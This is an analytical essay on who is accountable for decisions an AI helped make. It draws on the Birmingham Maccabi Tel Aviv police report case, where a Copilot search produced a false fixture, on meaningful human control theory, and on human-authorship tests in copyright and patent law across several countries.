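# Human authorship tests and accountability for AI-assisted decisions

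## What it means to be accountable for a decision an AI helped to make

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes, approves or signs after an AI has proposed, drafted or ranked the options. The person accountable for it must explain the outcome and bear the consequences if the decision was wrong. When such a decision goes badly, somebody has to judge whether the person who approved it had enough control to answer for it. Copyright offices and courts face a similar question about pictures and texts, and have had to settle a human authorship threshold, which is the least a person must contribute to a work made with AI for the law to treat that person as its author. Whether their answers are useful outside copyright is open to dispute.

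In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on crowd safety, had to consider whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a game at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police recommended keeping them out, and the group agreed. On 24 October the force gave the group a written report mentioning a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), relayed an interviewee's account that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A commander had prepared the report and the most senior level of the force had approved it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that some of the force's key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam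 also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them.

The MP Valerie Vaz asked the Home Secretary who was the most senior officer to have reviewed the evidence, "AI or otherwise", and signed off the decision. The reply, reproduced in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, was that the chief constable made the final decision on the force's recommendation. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had twice denied that the force used AI. He retired after the Home Secretary told MPs she had lost confidence in him, as Fox recounts in *Dr John Fox, Senior Lecturer in Police Studies, writes for The Conversation*. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating Guildford and two others for possible gross misconduct. One is a senior officer who took a lead role in compiling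 the briefing. The other is a staff member alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Two other officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC has reached no findings and says that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

It is unclear how much the AI's errors mattered. The group first decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before the written report, after an oral briefing that Cooke found did not contain the report's false statements. But he also thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they settled on their recommendation, and the group's chair meant to rely on the written report to reconsider the whole issue.

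### Causing, explaining, deserving blame and being liable

The word "responsible" covers several relations that are separate in the Birmingham case. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives everyday examples of each.

A person can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. If a running child shoves a guest into a vase and it breaks, the guest has helped to break it, but nobody should blame the guest. Being accountable means having to explain what happened. A driver who hits a parked car owes the owner an explanation, even if there is a good one, such as a small boy running into the road. The driver is to blame if the explanation is not good enough, for example if the driver was not paying attention. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce through damages, a fine or another sanction, and it can fall on people who deserve no blame.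 The paper's example is an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person can commit without knowing, or being able to know, that it was happening.

In Birmingham, causing a false statement, having to explain it and being at fault for it were separate matters. A staff member's search may have caused the statement, but the chief constable had to explain it to inspectors and to Parliament. He left his post before any disciplinary body had decided whether he was at fault.

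Some laws deliberately require people to explain themselves before anyone has proved they were at fault. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, as the 2009 paper describes it, a prosecutor only has to show that a shopkeeper sold food that failed the safety requirements, not how much she personally had to do with the contamination. The shopkeeper can then avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A similar rule for AI-assisted decisions would require the person who signed to prove that the checking was adequate, rather than asking how much of the decision was theirs.

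Moral philosophers often analyse responsibility in terms of control and knowledge. AI can weaken both, because the person may be unable to steer the output and may not know how it was produced. How much control is enough depends on the kind of responsibility. Tort and strict liability usually require only a fairly simple causal connection between the person and the harm, while criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

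### How AI enters a decision

The least intrusive arrangement is advice. A person asks, the system answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. The Copilot search began this way. An error gets through only if somebody adopts it, but an adopted answer can easily lose any record of its source. Once a false fixture appears in a police report under a commander's name, a reader has no reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot.

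In other cases the AI writes a document and a person signs it. According to Cao (2026) in *What Makes Creation Human?*, a paper on authorship and generative AI, the system in academic writing organises the language, synthesises the sources and proposes arguments, but judging whether the research question matters or the argument is new still takes someone who knows the field. The signer becomes a reviewer, someone who checks an AI's output before it takes effect. Errors get through when the reviewer doesn't correct them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely.

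Finally, a system may act unless a person stops it, so an error gets through if the person fails to intervene in time. Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that can swerve the aircraft out of danger. In a split-second emergency, the standing policy is for the pilot to defer to the system, though the pilot can override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot has plainly overridden theirs. The pilot decided to fly with the system switched on, and perhaps whether to check beforehand that it would leave room to do the right thing, but it is a stretch to say that the pilot "approved" the manoeuvre.

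People who sign off on an AI's output, or who don't object to it, can have very different amounts of control over the decision. A commander who reads a search result can call West Ham to confirm it, but a pilot with two seconds to spare has no time for a similar check.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to define real control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many diplomats, campaigners and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one, intended for cars and healthcare as well as weapons. It starts from the point that someone can be "in the loop" and still control very little, for example if their whole task is to press a button when a light goes on.

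Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and rescue a stranger, but cannot, fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, which leads them to two conditions, tracking and tracing.

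Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The definition, which draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is counterfactual, so a correct answer on one occasion is not sufficient. Suppose a commander relies on a system to tell her whether children are present at a target. The system would have to report children if they were present and report none if they were absent. If her reasons for attacking changed, its behaviour would have to change accordingly.

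An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition even though it performed very well on new pictures. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. By contrast, an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet the condition if planners give it separate lanes, because it then does not encounter them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count changing a system's surroundings as a legitimate way to secure control, and this matters as much for offices and hospitals as for roads.

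Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Likewise, a pilot who skipped the checks on the aircraft's systems may be responsible for a collision those systems later made unavoidable.

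The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that its use is their business but overestimate what it can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, which creates a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Something similar could happen in any organisation where the person who ran the AI search knows where a claim came from and the person who signs the report does not.

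Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage, meets both conditions of the 2018 account. The weapon is doing what she wants for her own bad reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument against this view, that a system must respond to reasons that really justify an action, not just to whatever moves the user. On that stricter reading, the commander's weapon is not under meaningful control, yet she is plainly to blame for the attack, so a finding that control was missing does not settle whether someone should be held accountable.

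The account is also difficult to use for judging an individual. Its two conditions describe a whole system of people and machines, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that they only need to hold for some of the people involved. A diagnostic system might meet them because its designers understood it well and accepted responsibility for it, even if the doctor who approved its output understood very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also left it to context how responsive a system must be and whose reasons count. AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own add to the difficulty because, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track the more distant ones. For example, it may follow an instruction without achieving the instruction's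 purpose.

### Why look to copyright

Copyright is a candidate model because it is a body of law in which officials already have to decide how much of a machine-made result is a particular person's doing. Cao supplies a philosophical reason to take the comparison seriously. For Cao, authorship is a position of accountability: an author is someone who can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. Cao also applies tracking and tracing to creative work, and concludes that counting a person's inputs is a mistake. Someone may enter prompt after prompt and pick the best result while only ever choosing among what the system happens to offer. Someone else may leave nearly all the execution to the AI and still determine the theme, the structure and the standard the work has to meet. What matters is whether the person's reasons made a difference to what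 the work became. One could put the same question to a reviewer: would she have rejected the draft if it had been wrong? (Cao does not claim to say how any copyright case should come out.)

One worry about using copyright's authorship test to assign accountability is that copyright confers a right, whereas professional rules impose burdens. People seeking copyright have an incentive to exaggerate their part in the work, while people facing a disciplinary panel have an incentive to play theirs down. A demanding threshold denies copyright to someone who contributed little, but as a test of accountability it would excuse a reviewer who contributed little, including one who signed without reading. An injured patient also needs someone to seek redress from, whereas a picture can go without a copyright owner.

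There are four competing views on who should be accountable. The first is that the person whose judgement shaped the result should answer for it. The second is that whoever holds the professional office or licence should answer, however little of the work they did. The third is that reviewers should answer for whether their checking was good enough. The fourth is that the organisation that builds or deploys the system should answer, regardless of which individual was at fault. For the Birmingham report, the first view would point to the people who researched and compiled it, the second to the chief constable, the third to each officer who read it before it went out, and the fourth to the police force or Microsoft.

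## The test applied by the United States Copyright Office

American authors own copyright as soon as they create a work, but they generally have to apply to the U.S. Copyright Office for registration before they can enforce it in court. The Office's examiners are therefore often the first officials to decide whether someone who used an AI did enough to be the author of the result. In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office explained how examiners should decide this in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Under the human authorship threshold stated in its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can cover the output of generative AI only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

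Expressive elements are the particular words, shapes, colours and other details that make up a work, as opposed to the idea behind it. Anyone may paint an elephant at sunset, because that is only an idea, but the pose and lighting of one painter's elephant are expression. The Office gives no number or percentage for "sufficient", and examiners must judge each work on its facts. The Supreme Court said in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that even a slight amount of creativity is enough. With AI, it is usually harder to decide whose creativity it was than whether there was enough.

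### The cases behind the test

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Office's refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Because Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the D.C. Circuit did not decide how much direction a person must give when using AI as a tool, as the law-firm blog IP & Media Law Updates points out in *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

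On that open question, the U.S. Copyright Office relies on cases about people who ask others to make things for them. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit thought up a sculpture and an artist sketched and made it. The Supreme Court treated the artist as an author, because an author is generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The D.C. Circuit had already said that the nonprofit's detailed suggestions did not make it a joint author. In *Andrien* (1991), a man told a printer exactly how to put together a set of maps, and the court accepted him as the author because the printer did only mechanical work. The user of an AI system is the author if the system is like the printer, but has only commissioned a work if the system is more like the sculptor.

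Some uses of AI raise no difficulty under this approach. A novelist can ask a chatbot for an outline and then write the book, and a film editor can use AI to remove a crowd from a scene. The Office also registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer performed the song, and an AI model trained on Travis's earlier recordings changed that singer's voice to Travis's while keeping the phrasing and dynamics of the performance. The Office considered that the AI had helped people realise their own expression and had not generated any expression itself.

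### What a prompt leaves open

To show why prompts are different, Office staff asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. They added a long string of terms for the lighting, focus and composition. The picture showed a cat with glasses and a pipe, but not the highly detailed wood they had also requested. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, or what it wore under the robe, so Gemini supplied these details. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

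The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. A detailed prompt may describe expressive elements, but the user doesn't control how the system acts on the description, and some systems rewrite the prompt first. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Authors Guild thought a prompt might be enough, but rarely. The Office agreed that better tools might one day reduce the system's role to something mechanical, which might then require a different conclusion.

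The Office's conclusion about prompts depends partly on the technology available at the time, which has since changed. In a court filing a year later, the Office excluded from consideration image models released from early 2025 onwards, which let a user revise a picture through successive instructions in plain English. A user who can change the cat's breed and then its pose, while keeping the rest of the picture the same, has much more control over the result than the Office's staff had with Gemini.

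Under the 2025 report, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not help either. The user is "re-rolling" the dice, in the Office's phrase, and has more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The work involved is irrelevant too, because *Feist* rejected the theory that labour, or "sweat of the brow", can earn copyright. (A Beijing court has given more weight to repeated prompting.)

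Some public commenters defended what scholars call authorship by adoption, in which a person becomes the author of something unplanned by accepting it. One publishers' association compared a persistent prompter to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the image matches the painter's vision. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental variation as his own. But the engraver's own hand would still have made that variation. The law professor Daniel Gervais offered the Office a closer comparison, arguing that someone who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset has not painted the one they find there.

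The Office agreed with Gervais that selecting a single output among options the user did not control is not authorship, however discerning the choice. This matters for applying the test to AI-assisted decisions, because many reviewers mostly accept or reject an AI's output.

### What a person can still claim

A person who puts their own work into an AI system keeps their rights in whatever part of it remains visible in the output. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving an image generator a hand-drawn image of a mask and roses, with a prompt for a realistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the placement of the features and the arrangement of the stems remained visible. The Office registered those elements but not the realistic lips, lighting or shadows, which the AI had supplied.

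The Office refused to register Ankit Sahni's *Suryast*. Sahni had photographed a sunset and used an AI app to redo the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office later said *Rose Enigma* was different because Sahni's photograph was not clearly visible in *Suryast*. It is unclear how much of an original must remain for an examiner to count it toward human authorship.

People can also claim copyright in how they select and arrange AI-generated material, but two or three elements are usually too few. In Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the pictures came from Midjourney, which generates images from text prompts. The Office registered the book before learning this. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. The new registration did not cover the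 pictures, although Kashtanova had used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts to make them. The Office accepted that edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship.

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by editing a generated image. He used inpainting, which lets a user mark one region of a picture and have the AI redo only that region. He made about 35 such edits, which took ten minutes according to Patry's *Cheese and AI* (2025). Invoke claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the regenerated parts, but not in the parts themselves. The Office refused registration in August 2024 but changed its mind after seeing a video of Keirsey at work, as IP Law Group recounts in *A Landmark Ruling*. It registered the image on 30 January 2025, the day after it released its report.

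The Office treats inpainting very differently from prompting, although every inpainted region is itself produced by a prompt. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) calls the distinction artificial and argues that a minimally creative arrangement should count however the person achieves it. The Office replies that inpainting tools let a user place individual elements, which prompts alone do not. That seems right for the systems the Office examined, where a prompter could only accept or reject a whole picture. It is much less persuasive for a system that reliably puts things where its user asks.

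### Allen v. Perlmutter

The most direct challenge to the Office's view of prompting comes from Jason Allen, who used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and won a state art competition with it. He applied for registration in September 2022 without mentioning AI, and the Office learned from national news coverage that he had used Midjourney. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed on 16 January, gives the Office's account of what followed.

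Allen said that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, asked for variations and eventually settled on a version he found acceptable. He then used Photoshop to correct flaws and adjust cosmetic details, and enlarged the image with other software. When the examiner asked for the prompts, he declined to provide them, comparing the request to explaining a magic trick. He instead described in general terms what they covered, such as subject, tone, colour, composition and period style.

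The examiner was willing to register what Allen had added in Photoshop if he disclaimed the Midjourney image by stating on the application that his claim did not cover it. Allen refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office denied his application and rejected two requests for reconsideration. In September 2024, he sued in federal court in Colorado.

Allen's main argument is about cameras. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company accused of copying a photograph argued that photographs come from a machine and have no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Allen argues that the case shows that a machine's involvement does not change the standard for authorship, and that an author need not make the work by hand. He adds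 that photographers get copyright even in lucky shots, and that the Office therefore holds AI users to a standard it has never applied to anyone else.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that authors can use machines and need not do the physical work, but it denies that Allen did anything comparable to posing a sitter. He did not claim to have specified how many people the picture would contain, what colour their dresses would be or where the light would fall. Midjourney advised users at the time that whatever they left out would be random, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Photographers don't own everything in the frame either. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), a court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the pose of the father and daughter in his picture, their clothes, or the church and blue sky behind them.

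I think the *Harney* point is the Office's best answer to the charge of a double standard, though no court has yet said so. Its argument that Allen's prompts could not have been enough "no matter how detailed" is weaker. The Office reasons that a written description of a complex picture will always leave important things out. If so, no prompt for a complex picture could ever be enough, and judging prompts case by case would be a formality.

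Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. The court had not ruled as of May 2026, when IP & Media Law Updates expected its decision to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough. A win for Allen might not settle that question, because he is challenging the Office under administrative law, which allows a court to set aside an arbitrary decision, and the Office says the proper remedy would be for it to reconsider the application. The Office also asks the court to defer to its judgment of the facts. But since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what the Copyright Act means, so the Office's 2025 report is not binding on them, though it may persuade them.

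### Whether control is a good stand-in for authorship

The Office has long said that prompters lack "ultimate creative control" over what the system generates. This may be a crude proxy for authorship. *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster on the *Zarya* decision, objects to an early version of the argument. The Office had reasoned that Kashtanova could not be the "master mind" of pictures they could not predict. But neither prediction nor control requires the other. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly what shapes his paint would make, and nobody doubts that he was the author of his paintings.

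By 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that authorship depends on how much control a person has over the work, not on whether they could foresee the result. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and where each addition went, and he physically carried out those choices himself. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in the woods cannot know when an animal will walk past, but has still chosen the location, angle and exposure. In both cases chance operates within limits the artist set, whereas Gemini determined most of the cat image.

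The Office still treats the variety of pictures that one prompt can produce as evidence that the prompter lacks control. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Midjourney lets users fix a "seed", the number from which it starts generating an image, and then returns nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. The user can then predict the second picture almost perfectly without having decided anything more about it. The list of details that the cat prompt left open is better evidence, because it would be just as long if Gemini had produced the same cat every time.

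Other critics say that the Office promises to look at each case but in practice refuses any claim to expression that an AI helped to form. IP & Media Law Updates reports this criticism and says that Sahni, who sued over *Suryast* in May 2026, may have a stronger case than Allen. Sahni started from his own photograph and chose the style, so it is hard to say exactly what he should disclaim. The Office's general answer to such complaints, in its 2026 brief, is that it has registered thousands of works made with AI, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier. This shows that using AI does not bar registration. But those registrations cover what people contributed themselves, so the number is not much of an answer to someone who says that directing the AI was the contribution.

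### Parts, effort and disclosure

Three features of the test matter for accountability. First, it divides a work into parts. Under the test, Kashtanova is the author of the words and layout of *Zarya*, but the images have no author. Applied to the Birmingham police report, the same method would let a commander claim the structure and conclusions but disown the reference to a football match that never happened.

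The U.S. Copyright Office also gives no credit for effort. Keirsey got his registration after ten minutes of editing, whereas Allen's 624 rounds of prompting gave him no claim to the Midjourney image. The Office even treats the 624 rounds as evidence against him, since someone in control of the result would not have needed so many. A reviewer's hours of checking would also be irrelevant under a test of this kind, unless the checking changed the document's content.

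Third, the Office depends on what applicants tell it, because it examines about half a million applications a year and cannot investigate how people made each work. Applicants must therefore disclose AI-generated material if a work contains more than a trivial amount of it, and exclude that material from their claim. A brief statement is enough, and applicants don't have to list the tools they used or work out percentages. This duty is older than generative AI. For example, a publisher registering a new edition of a public-domain novel with a new introduction has to disclaim the novel in the same way.

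An inaccurate application can cause trouble later, because courts presume that the facts stated in the certificate are correct. They can cancel this benefit, but only if someone discovers the deception. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a judge invalidated a registration whose owner had knowingly failed to exclude material by someone else. The Office discovered Midjourney's part in *Zarya* only after registering the book, and it never saw Allen's prompts. Keirsey succeeded after producing a video of the whole process. In Birmingham, the chief constable denied that AI had been used, so an official trying to separate the human contribution from the machine's would have started with the wrong facts.

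## Authorship tests in other countries and in patent law

A German court shares the U.S. Copyright Office's doubts about prompting but applied a different test. In AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a judgment of 13 February, the Munich Local Court (Amtsgericht, or AG) had to decide whether a man owned copyright in three logos he had made with generative AI. An acquaintance had copied them onto his own website. The two men had already argued about whether AI output could have copyright, and the claimant had threatened to sue if the other used the logos without permission. The court suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest, but it heard the case because it could not show that this was their only purpose.

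### Three logos in Munich

Under EU law, copyright protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personality through free and creative choices. AG München accepted that a person can meet this standard by prompting an AI, even step by step, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so much that the whole output counts as the person's own original creation. It is not enough to pick one result from several suggestions or to give the AI many instructions that leave the outcome open. The person claiming copyright bears the burden of proof.

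The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after each cut against the statue in his head. The defendant said the claimant was more like a customer placing an order. The court went through the prompts for each logo to decide which comparison was more accurate.

The first logo showed a book with a paragraph sign floating in front of a laptop screen. The claimant had written two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people could read legislation, and the court found no creative decision in them.

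The second, an envelope in front of a building with columns, came from a 1,700-character prompt that the claimant had "formulated and tested". AG München gave him no credit for the time and care, or for paying for a premium version of the AI, because copyright rewards the result of creative activity and not investment or diligence. It also found the prompt too general. He had asked for a design that was "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", offered the AI a choice of waves, rays, concentric circles and other shapes, and specified deep navy but left any additional colours to the AI. The court saw no difference between this and a written commission to a human designer, where a client who asks for something original still relies on the designer to supply the originality.

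The third logo combined a handshake with a ringing bell, for an app that tells people about jobs. The claimant chose one of four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes. Some corrected obvious mistakes, such as fingers of the wrong colour. The claimant also asked for one hand to be more feminine and for the bell to look "more artistic". The court regarded most of these requests as craft or open-ended instruction, with at most a slight influence on features the AI had already shaped.

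The Munich rule seems harsh when applied to one of the instructions. The claimant wanted the hand in the suit sleeve to have darker skin and the other hand lighter skin, to represent diversity. This was a definite choice made for a reason, so it would count toward authorship on Cao's account, which depends on whether a person's reasons made a difference to the work. Under the Munich rule, it counts only if the person's other choices are also strong enough to dominate the result.

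Dominance would be a poor test of accountability for the same reason. If the arrangement of the two hands had offended the app's users, the fact that the AI drew most of the logo would hardly have excused the claimant.

### Prompts and records in China

Chinese courts also require original human input, but some have ruled that prompting can provide it. The best-known case is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman, and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. Liu used the image to illustrate a poem online, without Li's watermark. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*.

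Li submitted a video that re-created the process. Li first chose a model and an add-on model, then wrote a prompt describing the woman's face and hair, the light and the type of film. Li also listed things the picture should not contain, copying most of the list from an online forum, and set several numerical parameters, including the seed. After seeing the first picture, Li changed the weight of the add-on, then changed the seed by one, then added words such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu copied the fourth picture.

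The Beijing Internet Court accepted that Stable Diffusion had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours. It found that Li had contributed by designing the figure through prompts, setting the layout through parameters, and making adjustments until the picture was right. During the trial, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The judges concluded that other users would have made different pictures, and that Li's was therefore not a mechanical result that anybody would have reached.

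The U.S. Copyright Office, by contrast, treats variety in the pictures as a sign that the user lacks control. But the Office was considering different pictures from the same prompt, whereas Li's pictures changed because Li changed the input. Li's demonstration is therefore better evidence that the user's choices mattered, though it is not conclusive. Changing the seed by one also produced a different picture, and people don't choose a seed for its artistic merit.

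The Beijing judges also considered the comparison with a commission and rejected it. They reasoned that a commissioned artist is the author because the artist has a will and puts their own judgement into the painting. An AI model has no will, so in their view the user is the only candidate for authorship and is creating with a tool. This is a good argument against treating the AI as the author, but it doesn't show that the user is the author, because a picture may have no author.

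In *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, Elmahjub (2025) argues that raw AI output should belong to the public, because generative AI breaks the causal chain between what a person intends and the work's final form. On his view, anyone who wants copyright in the output must justify the exception. Much of his argument rests on how unpredictable the systems are, so it is less convincing for someone like Li, who could reproduce the picture and change it by changing the settings.

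Li also submitted Stable Diffusion's licence as evidence. The licensor claimed no rights in what users generate and made users "accountable for the Output". The licence therefore gave users both the benefit of the output and accountability for it, although it made them accountable whether or not they had contributed enough to be authors.

On 19 March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang became the first in China to refuse copyright in AI-generated pictures. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the claimant had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs and posted them with her prompts. After licensing talks with a group of companies failed, the companies used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified these over several rounds, and sold the chairs. She sued for 200,000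 yuan and lost, and a higher court in Suzhou rejected her appeal. China Law Insight, which calls the case *Feng v. Dongshan*, adds that the court also refused copyright in the prompts.

Feng could not regenerate her pictures. Almost identical prompts produced noticeably different chairs, which the court took as evidence that the designs did not express her own choices. It wanted clear records of how she had changed the AI's first output, for example by refining the prompts or adjusting parameters. The ruling does not conflict with *Li v. Liu*, according to Technology's Legal Edge, because Li had refined the picture, while Feng had claimed the first output. A ruling from Changshu fits this reading. According to the National Law Review, the judges there logged in to the creator's Midjourney account, looked through the successive prompts, and protected a picture that the creator had also edited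 with other software.

Still, failing to regenerate a picture does not prove a lack of control, because someone may have worked carefully on every detail without saving the seed.

The Beijing Internet Court has since become stricter about records. In a case it announced in September 2025, a creator called Zhou claimed copyright in a picture of a cat-shaped pendant but had no record of generating it. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou used the AI software to describe an existing image in words and offered the result as a reconstruction. The court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation". Li had also re-created the process afterwards, but from the original prompts and settings. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, and records of what they selected and modified.

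Similar records would help show how a reviewer handled an AI's draft. They would be more reliable than an account given after something went wrong, when the reviewer already knows which sentence they should have questioned.

### Japan's list of factors

In Japan, an expert council issued guidance in March 2024 rather than waiting for court cases to accumulate. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* summarises it. Under the guidance, the user of an AI is the author if they used it as a tool, which requires both a creative intention and a creative contribution. Someone who only types "Draw a cat" has not contributed enough.

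Detailed instructions count as a creative contribution if they specify creative expression, but long ones that merely suggest an idea do not. Making many attempts does not count in itself, but repeatedly checking the output and correcting the instructions may. This is more generous than the U.S. Copyright Office's view of repeated prompting. Selecting one output from several does not count in itself either, although under the guidance some elements of choice may be creative. Copyright generally protects creative changes that people make to the output afterwards.

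Police in Chiba prefecture have relied on similar reasoning. According to Currier, a blogger relaying press reports, they referred a man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated picture on his book cover. The picture's creator said he had used more than 20,000 prompts, and the police considered him sufficiently involved in making it. This is an allegation, not a court ruling. Under the Japanese guidance, the number of prompts would matter only if the creator had checked and corrected the results along the way.

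### The United Kingdom's "necessary arrangements"

British law assigns an author to some works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The author is deemed to be whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work, and protection lasts 50 years. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a person who prompts a general-purpose AI will usually be the author. On this reading, Feng and the Munich claimant might both have had copyright in Britain without showing any creative influence.

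The section applies only to original works. Since 1988 the courts have come to define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting their personality and creative choices, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could qualify. The UK Government thinks a court would be unlikely to decide that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But no case has settled what would make a machine's work original.

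The rule may not last long. Ministers introduced it to encourage investment in AI when computer-generated works were difficult and expensive to produce. The government has found minimal evidence that anyone uses it, and 78% of respondents to its online survey questions on the rule did not want to keep it. On 18 March 2026 it proposed removing the rule unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping ordinary copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. The proposal did not change the law, but RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* describes removal as likely.

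The rule may have faults as copyright law, but it identifies an author without requiring anyone to measure that person's contribution. A similar rule for AI-assisted decisions would make whoever arranged for the AI to do the work accountable for the result, which would leave fewer responsibility gaps. It would be hard to decide whose arrangements were necessary when, for example, an employee typed the prompt but a manager chose the system and told staff to use it.

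### Conception in patent law

Under patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, because inventors do not have to express anything in a particular form. In the United States, conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that conception requires a specific solution, not just a goal or a research plan. The idea must be clear enough for someone of ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research or experiment, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

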